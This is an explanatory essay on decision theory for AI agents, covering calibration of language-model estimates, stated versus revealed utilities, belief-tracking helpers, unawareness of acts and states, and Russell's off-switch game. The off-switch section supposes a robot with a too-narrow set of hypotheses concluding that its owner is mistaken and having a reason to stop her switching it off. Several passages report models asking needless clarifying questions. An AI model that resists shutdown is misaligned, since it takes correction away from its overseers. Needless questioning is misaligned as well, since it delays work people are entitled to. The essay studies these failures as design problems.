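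Errors in an agent's probability estimates are costly near a decision threshold. The Mozilla controller was slightly overconfident when it undid changes. In a validation sample, it was right in only 72% of these cases, below the 75% needed to make undoing worthwhile. Correcting this lowered its average cost per failure from $16.18 to $14.16. But a simple rule, "rerun the test once, then ask a person", cost $13.23, and the difference between this rule and the corrected controller was not statistically significant.

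The simulated coding task has limitations, most of which Vatsa and Eiers point out. The reasoned choices came from an older model than the probability estimates, so the gap between the two may be too large. Claude also wrote the simulated world, including its probabilities, which may have made them unusually easy for another copy of Claude to guess. The world's list of states was designed to be sufficient, so the experiment shows what a model does with a well-posed problem but doesn't test how well anyone can pose one.

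Changing how the problem was posed affected the time at least as much as replacing the model's reasoned choices with a solver. The solver in the table ignored some hidden facts about the task. A version that tracked their probabilities took 27.9 minutes, saving about as much time again as the first solver had. A version that treated the most likely hidden state as certain got stuck in loops and averaged 238.8 minutes.

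### Whether models act on the beliefs they state

A model's stated probabilities may not reflect what it has learned. A programmer who uses them in a calculation can check this by comparing them with the model's choices.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write code. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, and the researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. For each contract, the model gave its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If the probability of success is p, the expected profit is p − (1 − p), so an agent that cared only about expected profit would accept whenever p was above one half.

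Nearly all the decisions fitted a threshold of this kind, though the models were more cautious. If a model with no profit so far accepts only above 0.7, then a gain of $1 and a loss of $1 balance at that point:

0.7 × u(+$1) + 0.3 × u(−$1) = 0.

The model must therefore weight losing a dollar about 2.3 times as heavily as gaining one. Barkan and colleagues worked out a utility function this way for every model and concluded that all the models chose approximately rationally given their own stated odds.

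But those odds were too high. All the models were overconfident, and GPT 4.1 made almost no profit because it kept accepting contracts it couldn't fulfil. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective after a few failures, and its profits rose. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 paper *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reports a similar pattern.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave four model settings the details of patients in four medical tasks, such as detecting heart disease. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability that the patient was ill. In a separate one, it diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy, or declined to decide. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about the patient, its decision should add no information about whether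 the patient is actually ill.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 50 of them as ill. If 20 of those 50 have the disease and only 10 of the others do, the model's decisions contain information that the 30% estimate doesn't. Yamin and colleagues found such information in all 16 combinations of model and task, though the amount was usually modest. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by 5–6% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5, and by 15% for the smaller Llama-4 Scout. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the choices were consistent with a model that is more likely to treat a patient as ill when its stated probability is higher.

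These results are compatible with the near-rational choices in the contract experiment. In that experiment, each model gave its probabilities and its decision in the same reply, so it could make one fit the other. A threshold on the stated probabilities can also predict most decisions even when the exceptions carry information that the probabilities leave out. A calculation based on stated probabilities therefore discards some of the model's information, but it can still produce better decisions if the model uses that information poorly, as Opus did in the coding task.

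### Stated and revealed utilities

Models are less reliable about their utilities. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the same medical tasks to infer how heavily each model weighed a missed disease, a false alarm and a refusal to decide. If a missed disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, for example, diagnosing illness is better than declaring the patient healthy when 4p > 1 − p, or p > 0.2, where p is the probability of illness. The probabilities at which a model changes its decision therefore reveal the relative weights. The researchers also asked the models to state these weights directly. The table shows how often the inferred and the stated weights, each combined with the model's stated probabilities, gave the model's actual decision.

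| Model | Costs it stated | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The last column shows that repeating a model's own estimate back to it made its decisions more consistent, but also made the model behave as if the penalty for refusing to decide had risen. This is a drawback of putting a specification into a prompt, where changing the probabilities can also change the utilities. In a solver, they are separate inputs. When the researchers told the models which penalties to use, the decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but often by too little or too much.

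Stronger models may have less trouble with this. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes the same decision as a probability above which to act, as penalties for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. For example, a threshold of 0.2 is equivalent to a bet that wins $4 or loses $1. Weaker models changed their thresholds depending on the description, and often required better odds when the decision was described as a bet. The strongest models mostly kept the same threshold across all three descriptions.

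### Giving an agent beliefs to consult

In both medical studies, the model was given all the relevant evidence. An agent that explores its surroundings also has to remember what it has seen and work out what remains possible. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate program to do this and let the agent consult it.

One of the three test environments is a simulated home, described in text, where the agent has to find objects and use them. If an egg could be in any of five places, the program gives each a probability of 0.2. When the agent looks in the fridge and finds no egg, the program lowers the fridge's probability to zero and raises the other four to 0.25. The agent can ask where the egg might be, and in some versions it can also check whether a planned action is possible.

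All three models tested did better or finished sooner with both kinds of help than alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained little in the two environments it had almost mastered, but much more in the third, a grid it could only partly see. Remembering past observations explained only some of the benefit. In a test with the two smaller models, a program that recorded what the agent had seen, but not where unseen objects might be, helped less.

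Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the probabilities mattered, by making some hiding places much more likely than others. With five places, their distribution would give probabilities of about 0.50, 0.21, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.07. An agent that searched the likeliest places first would need two searches on average, while one that knew only the list of places would need three. In the experiment, agents with and without the probabilities scored similarly, but those with them took fewer steps.

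These gains came partly from information that the researchers put in by hand. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that the game had placed in the bin. It failed when it could only check whether actions were possible, because it used up its moves searching places where the game never puts eggs. The belief program left those places out because the researchers knew the game's rules. The experiment shows that accurate beliefs help an agent, but not how to obtain them in an unfamiliar home.

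### Who frames the problem

Pathfinder's builders had to question an expert for many hours to get their probabilities. A language model can now estimate many such probabilities from a short description, and developers can correct the estimates using logs or simulations. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), researchers saved the state of a software environment and tried each permitted action from that state. They used the results to train a controller to predict each action's chance of success, its cost and its risk of a critical error. People still specified the utility function that combined these predictions. In effect, the researchers measured Shaffer's deliberative counterfactuals, which they can do only where they can restore the environment to its saved state.

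Deciding what belongs in the problem is the rarer skill. Every method here started with a list of possible moves. Vatsa and Eiers suggest adding a new move to the list when the model repeatedly uses it with success in some situation.

The choice of states is harder to check. Vatsa and Eiers prove a limit on the harm from grouping different situations into one state. If the expected loss from each move, followed by the best possible play, differs by at most ε between any two situations in a group, grouping adds at most 2ε per decision. If ε is a tenth of a customer turn, a conversation with 20 decisions takes at most four extra turns. But a programmer who hasn't noticed a relevant fact can't calculate ε, and Vatsa and Eiers leave the best choice of states as an open problem.

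Models can do some of this work too. Claude wrote the phone controllers' rules, message templates and solver from the troubleshooting guide, under the researchers' direction. Two rounds of corrections then reduced the failures from 20 to 12 to 5 per 114 tasks. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in reading the conversation or carrying out a step. Vatsa and Eiers have not yet tested a controller built from their recipe without a person involved.

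In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent influenced what its model of the world should cover. Before each action, it wrote down what it believed about its surroundings and what it still needed to know. A larger model then used records of other attempts to correct the beliefs and answer the questions, and the agent trained on the results. In the simulated home, a small agent trained this way and then with reinforcement learning succeeded in 83.1% of tasks, compared with 76.8% for a similar agent that had learned to predict its next observation. Some of the difference may come from the larger model, which wrote training material only for the first agent in that environment. But the result suggests that an agent can help identify what it needs to know.

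An agent also has to judge whether a gap in its specification matters. Suppose someone looking for a flat hasn't said whether she cares more about rent or distance. If one flat is both the cheapest and the nearest, the agent can choose it without asking. If the cheapest flat is far away, it should ask which matters more to her, and if no flat meets her requirements, it should propose changing one of them. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested models on such problems. The models could recognise when a request needed clarifying or changing, but they tended to ask questions or propose changes even when the right choice was already clear.

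## How to design a machine whose specification is known to be incomplete

Designers can build a machine without first filling every gap in its specification. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, considers standard decision theory essentially correct for agents who are aware of all their options and every relevant possibility, and who can judge precisely how probable and how desirable those possibilities are. He thinks people rarely meet both conditions. He adds that the theory leaves out uncertainty about how valuable results are and about what our acts would do. Researchers have proposed a different remedy for each shortfall, but each remedy has a drawback and requires new information that somebody has to get right.

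### Missing probabilities

A designer who can't give a single probability may be able to give a range. Suppose a kitchen robot can break an egg into the bowl or into a saucer. With the reworked utilities for Shaffer's example, the bowl scores 6p and the saucer 3.5 + 1.5p, where p is the probability that the egg is good. The eggs come from a new supplier, and the designer can say only that p is between 0.7 and 0.95. Her best guess is 0.85.

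| Act | p = 0.7 | p = 0.85 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Saucer | 4.55 | 4.775 | 4.925 |

A robot that uses the best guess will choose the bowl. A common cautious rule is to find each act's lowest expected utility across the range and choose the act for which this is highest. Under this rule the robot chooses the saucer, whose lowest expected utility is 4.55, compared with 4.2 for the bowl. The saucer's expected utility is 0.35 higher than the bowl's if the supplier is as bad as the designer fears, but 0.775 lower if it is as good as she hopes.

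The rule ignores the rest of the range, so widening the range as a precaution can only make the robot more timid. If the range starts at exactly zero, the robot will never become less timid, because Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability of zero. The worst-case agent that Aryal and colleagues built in 2026 similarly depended on a set of hypotheses the researchers chose.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) allows a person to have a set of probabilities and utilities. She ranks one act at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every combination in the set. Under this rule, the robot can't rank the bowl against the saucer, because the saucer is better when p is below 0.78 and the bowl is better when p is above 0.78. The designer can program the robot to look for more evidence whenever it can't rank two acts. If the supplier's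 records raised the lower limit on p to 0.8, the bowl would be better across the whole range.

Qualitative decision theory, which AI researchers developed largely in the 1990s, uses general comparisons in place of exact numbers. A designer might specify that older eggs are more likely to be rotten and that a rotten egg does more harm in the bowl than in the saucer. A program can infer that an egg's age favors using the saucer, but not how old the egg must be for the saucer to be the better choice. If an old egg smells fresh, the two influences conflict, and the program can't determine which is stronger. The approach is more useful for talking to people, who can say that they would rather have eggs than porridge without rating either.

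### Acts that nobody listed

In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) consider a decision maker who knows she may have overlooked some acts. They add an act called "explore" to a Markov decision process. Exploring doesn't change the state, but it may reveal a new act, which she can then try. Whether she can learn to do nearly as well as possible depends on how quickly her chance of discovering a new act falls as her attempts fail.

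Suppose a robot doesn't know that it can make toast, and this is the only act it has left to discover. If its t-th attempt succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1), the chance that it still hasn't found the act after t attempts is

1/2 × 2/3 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1),

which is 1% after 99 attempts. If the t-th attempt succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1)², the chance is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)). That is 50.5% after 99 attempts, and it never falls below one half.

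Halpern and colleagues prove that a decision maker can learn to act almost optimally if the sum of her probabilities of finding a missing act, taken over all future attempts, grows without limit. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is sure to succeed, there are problems in which she can't, even if she knows how many acts are missing and how much the best one is worth. How long learning takes depends on how fast the sum grows. If it grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, the time is manageable, but if it grows like the logarithm of the logarithm, the time is exponential.

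The URMAX algorithm explores each state until the chances of a discovery on each attempt add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is an acceptable probability of failure. With ten states and δ = 0.1, the target is about 6. A robot that tests control settings at random, with a constant 5% chance of a discovery, should explore each state 120 times. If its chance on the t-th attempt is 1/(t + 1), it needs about 610 attempts per state. URMAX doesn't need to know how many states or acts there are, because it starts with low guesses and keeps raising them.

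The robot has to know the discovery probability, which is hard to estimate for an act nobody has thought of. If the designer believes the chance is 5% per attempt and it is really 0.1%, the robot will give up after 120 attempts with an 89% chance of having missed the toast. Exploring may also be more harmful than in the model, since a robot that tries random control settings beside a gas cooker could start a fire.

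Halpern and colleagues consider missing states less of a problem, because an agent that knows its acts can try them and discover new states. But the agent has to be able to tell that a state is new. For example, a robot that can classify eggs only as good or rotten will put a hard-boiled egg in one of those two classes.

### Learning from an adviser

*Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that can find such a missing distinction with an expert's help. The expert stays silent until the agent's results fall too far short of the best possible, then mentions an act that would have been better on the last occasion. If the act is new to the agent, the agent adds it to its list.

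Conflicting advice can reveal a missing state. Suppose a kitchen robot puts a good egg in the bin on Monday, and the expert says it should have used the bowl. On Tuesday the robot puts what it takes to be another good egg in the bowl, and the expert says the bin would have been better. The robot's descriptions of the two eggs are identical, so it can infer that it has overlooked something. It asks what was different, and the expert replies that Tuesday's egg was hard-boiled. The robot asks a similar question when two results look the same to it but bring different rewards.

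The robot can't check which of its earlier eggs were hard-boiled. Innes and Lascarides therefore have the agent discard its old records when it discovers such a variable, but keep the probabilities it learned from them as the starting point for a larger model.

The experiments used randomly generated problems with 12, 24 and 36 variables. At the start, the agent knew of only one thing it could control and one outcome. Over 5,000 trials it learned the best policy in all three problems, and it learned faster than a version that started again from nothing after each discovery. With a more tolerant expert, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy, because the expert stopped giving advice once the results were good enough.

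*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extended the method to sequences of decisions. In one test, a robot had to fetch coffee for its owner, and at first it knew only how to move and whether she had her coffee. With a tolerant expert, it usually never learned that it could take an umbrella, which would have improved its reward only slightly. The method also worked in a simulated factory with 774,144 combinations of state and act, where the agent at first assumed that its only goal was to connect two parts.

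Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's shortfall eventually drops to the level the expert tolerates. The proof assumes an expert who knows the whole problem, never makes a mistake and shares a formal language with the agent. Such an expert could help a robot that knows less than its owner, but not a robot whose specification omits something nobody has thought of.

### Acts as programs

Savage's definition requires a designer to list the states before she can describe an act. Blume and colleagues instead define acts as short programs, such as "if the egg smells, throw it away, otherwise break it into the saucer". A person ranks the programs, and the states and outcomes come afterwards, as part of a representation theorem.

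The main axiom concerns two lists of programs that, for every combination of test results, contain the same basic acts equally often. A person who satisfies it can't prefer every program on one list to its counterpart on the other. Blume and colleagues prove that if she can rank all the programs and her ranking satisfies the axiom, it matches expected utility for some set of states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities. The states can be the possible combinations of test results, so n yes-or-no tests give at most 2ⁿ states. If she can't rank some programs, the states must also cover the ways she might make up her mind.

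This lets a machine represent a user who describes the world differently from the machine's designer. In one experiment, 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery when they read how many patients survived each treatment, but 44% did when they read how many died. The figures were equivalent, so on Savage's account each treatment was the same act under both descriptions. Blume and colleagues can treat "90 live" and "10 die" as separate tests for a user who does not recognise that they are equivalent.

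Adding a distinction is also easier. If the designer adds the test "is the egg hard-boiled?", the number of possible states doubles, but the old programs still run because they don't use the new test. She then needs the user to rank some programs that use it.

Bjorndahl and Halpern go further and describe acts by their results. A policymaker might compare "make the minimum wage $15" with doing nothing, without specifying what would happen to jobs. They interpret the act as moving to the nearest state in which the description is true. Lewis's imaging needed somebody to supply judgements of nearness, but Bjorndahl and Halpern infer them from the policymaker's preferences. Those preferences reveal only what she believes, and she may be wrong about the effect on jobs.

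Someone still has to supply the tests and the basic acts. Blume and colleagues leave for future work the question of how an agent becomes aware of new tests.

### Missing utilities

When nobody knows the right utility function, *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* recommends trying several plausible ones and comparing the results. If the same act comes out best under all of them, not knowing which is right does no harm. Pathfinder's builders had used a similar check to decide which of the program's outputs to withhold.

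Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a machine's reward function to a contract. The ideal, according to *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), is a complete contingent contract, which covers every circumstance that could arise. Real contracts usually leave things out. A caterer's contract, for example, wouldn't forbid stealing eggs from the neighbours, but the caterer knows from law and custom not to. A robot rewarded for making omelets has only its reward function and what it has learned elsewhere to guide it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build machines that can fill the gaps as people do, by drawing on the rules and norms that surround a contract.

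A machine can also treat the right utility function as something it doesn't know and let a person correct it. Stuart Russell and three colleagues analysed this idea with a model called the off-switch game. Suppose a robot finds some mouldy cheese in the fridge. Its credence that the owner wants the cheese gone is 0.7, in which case throwing it away is worth 4. Otherwise it is an expensive blue cheese, and throwing it away is worth −6. Leaving it alone is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, its expected utility is

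0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1.

It can instead announce its plan and wait, so that the owner can switch it off if she wants to keep the cheese. Waiting is worth

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8.

The robot therefore gains 1.8 by leaving the decision to her. In general, if the act is worth u to her, waiting gives the expected value of the larger of u and 0. If she knows what she wants and the delay itself loses no value, this is never less than the robot can get by deciding for itself. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 2.8 − 4.6e, which is better than acting at once as long as e is below about 0.39.

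This benefit depends on the robot's uncertainty matching the evidence. Suppose the designer sets the robot's credence that the owner wants the cheese gone at 0.99, when the evidence supports only 0.7, and interrupting her reduces the payoff by 0.1. The robot calculates that acting is worth 3.90 and waiting 3.86, so it throws the cheese away. With a credence of 0.7, acting would be worth 1 and waiting 2.7.

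The problem is worse if the right utility function isn't among those the robot considers. Suppose its only hypotheses are that the owner dislikes mouldy cheese a little and that she dislikes it a lot. Throwing the cheese away is a good idea under both hypotheses, so the robot has no reason to ask her, because no answer would change its mind. If she reached for the off switch, it would conclude that she was making a mistake, and it might have a reason to stop her.

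The 2026 experiments suggest that language models don't yet judge well when to defer. Li, Lin and colleagues found that models asked needless questions, and Yamin, Tang and colleagues found that models' stated costs often didn't match their decisions. A designer who wants a model to defer at a particular point should therefore measure when it defers rather than rely on the model's own account.

### Unfamiliar situations

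Deferring is fairly simple when the machine's own estimates reflect its doubt, as they did in Vatsa and Eiers's controller for software tests. A kitchen robot could also consult a language model, as their phone controller did. The model was trained on text about hard-boiled eggs and might well suggest what to do with one, but a robot that is 99% sure its hard-boiled egg is an ordinary good egg has no reason to consult the model.

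The robot therefore needs a way to detect unfamiliar situations. It might measure each egg's weight and smell, and ask for help when these would be improbable for both a good egg and a rotten one. A duck egg would probably be heavy enough to make the robot ask for help, but a hard-boiled hen's egg wouldn't, because it weighs and smells much the same as a raw one. The designer has to specify what the detector measures and how improbable a reading must be to trigger it, and this specification can be incomplete in the same way as the original.

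It also raises false alarms. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 eggs are unfamiliar, and that the detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the ordinary eggs. It will then refer 90 unfamiliar eggs and 495 ordinary ones to the owner, and miss 10. If each missed egg costs 5 and each referral 0.5, the total cost is

585 × 0.5 + 10 × 5 = 342.5,

compared with 500 if the robot never asks for help. If each referral costs 1, the total rises to 635, and the robot would do better without the detector. The 90% is the least reliable of these figures, because the designer can test the detector only on unusual eggs that she has thought of.

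A machine that hands a decision to a person also needs something safe to do until the person responds. A kitchen robot can leave an egg alone until its owner comes in, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop abruptly while its passenger works out what to do.

Some people want humans to make certain decisions even when the machine recognises the situation. A commenter on *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* argued that when a policy will harm some people, such as a cut in health insurance subsidies, somebody should feel responsible and answer for it, even if a machine would choose better. A designer who agrees has to list those decisions in advance, because the machine's confidence won't identify them.

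### What each design still needs

| Design | Main cost | What somebody still has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Range of probabilities with a cautious rule | lower utility when the worst case isn't the true one | the limits of the range |
| Qualitative comparisons | often no recommendation | the direction of each influence |
| Exploring for new acts | time, and the risk of accidents | the chance of a discovery |
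| Learning from an adviser | the adviser's attention | the adviser's knowledge of the whole problem |
| Acts as programs | many comparisons for the user to make | the tests and the basic acts |
| Deferring because the utilities are uncertain | interruptions | the list of possible utility functions, and the person's answers |
| Handing over unfamiliar situations | false alarms and delay | what the detector measures, and who takes over |

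Several of these requirements are easier to meet than the original one. A designer who can't say exactly how many eggs are good may still be confident that at least 70% are. An adviser who can't list everything that matters in a kitchen might still notice when a robot has made a mistake. The discovery probability and the detector are harder to get right, because they concern things the designer hasn't thought of.

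All the designs also rely on some knowledge of causes. The cautious robot assumed that a rotten egg would ruin the omelet, although its designer could have added uncertain causal laws as extra states and given those a range of probabilities too. In the off-switch game, the robot had to believe that the owner would notice its announcement and that the switch would work.

A designer can also protect a machine against gaps she hasn't identified by making it favour acts that keep its options open. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes models in which a person first picks a menu of options and later chooses from it. The less aware the person is of the states that matter, the more they prefer a flexible menu. Breaking an egg into a saucer is similarly flexible. If the egg contains something that nobody listed, such as a half-formed chick, the five eggs in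 the bowl are still fine and the robot can decide what to do next. With the reworked utilities, using the saucer loses one point whenever the egg is good. The designer doesn't have to know what might be in the egg, as long as she knows it will stay in the saucer.
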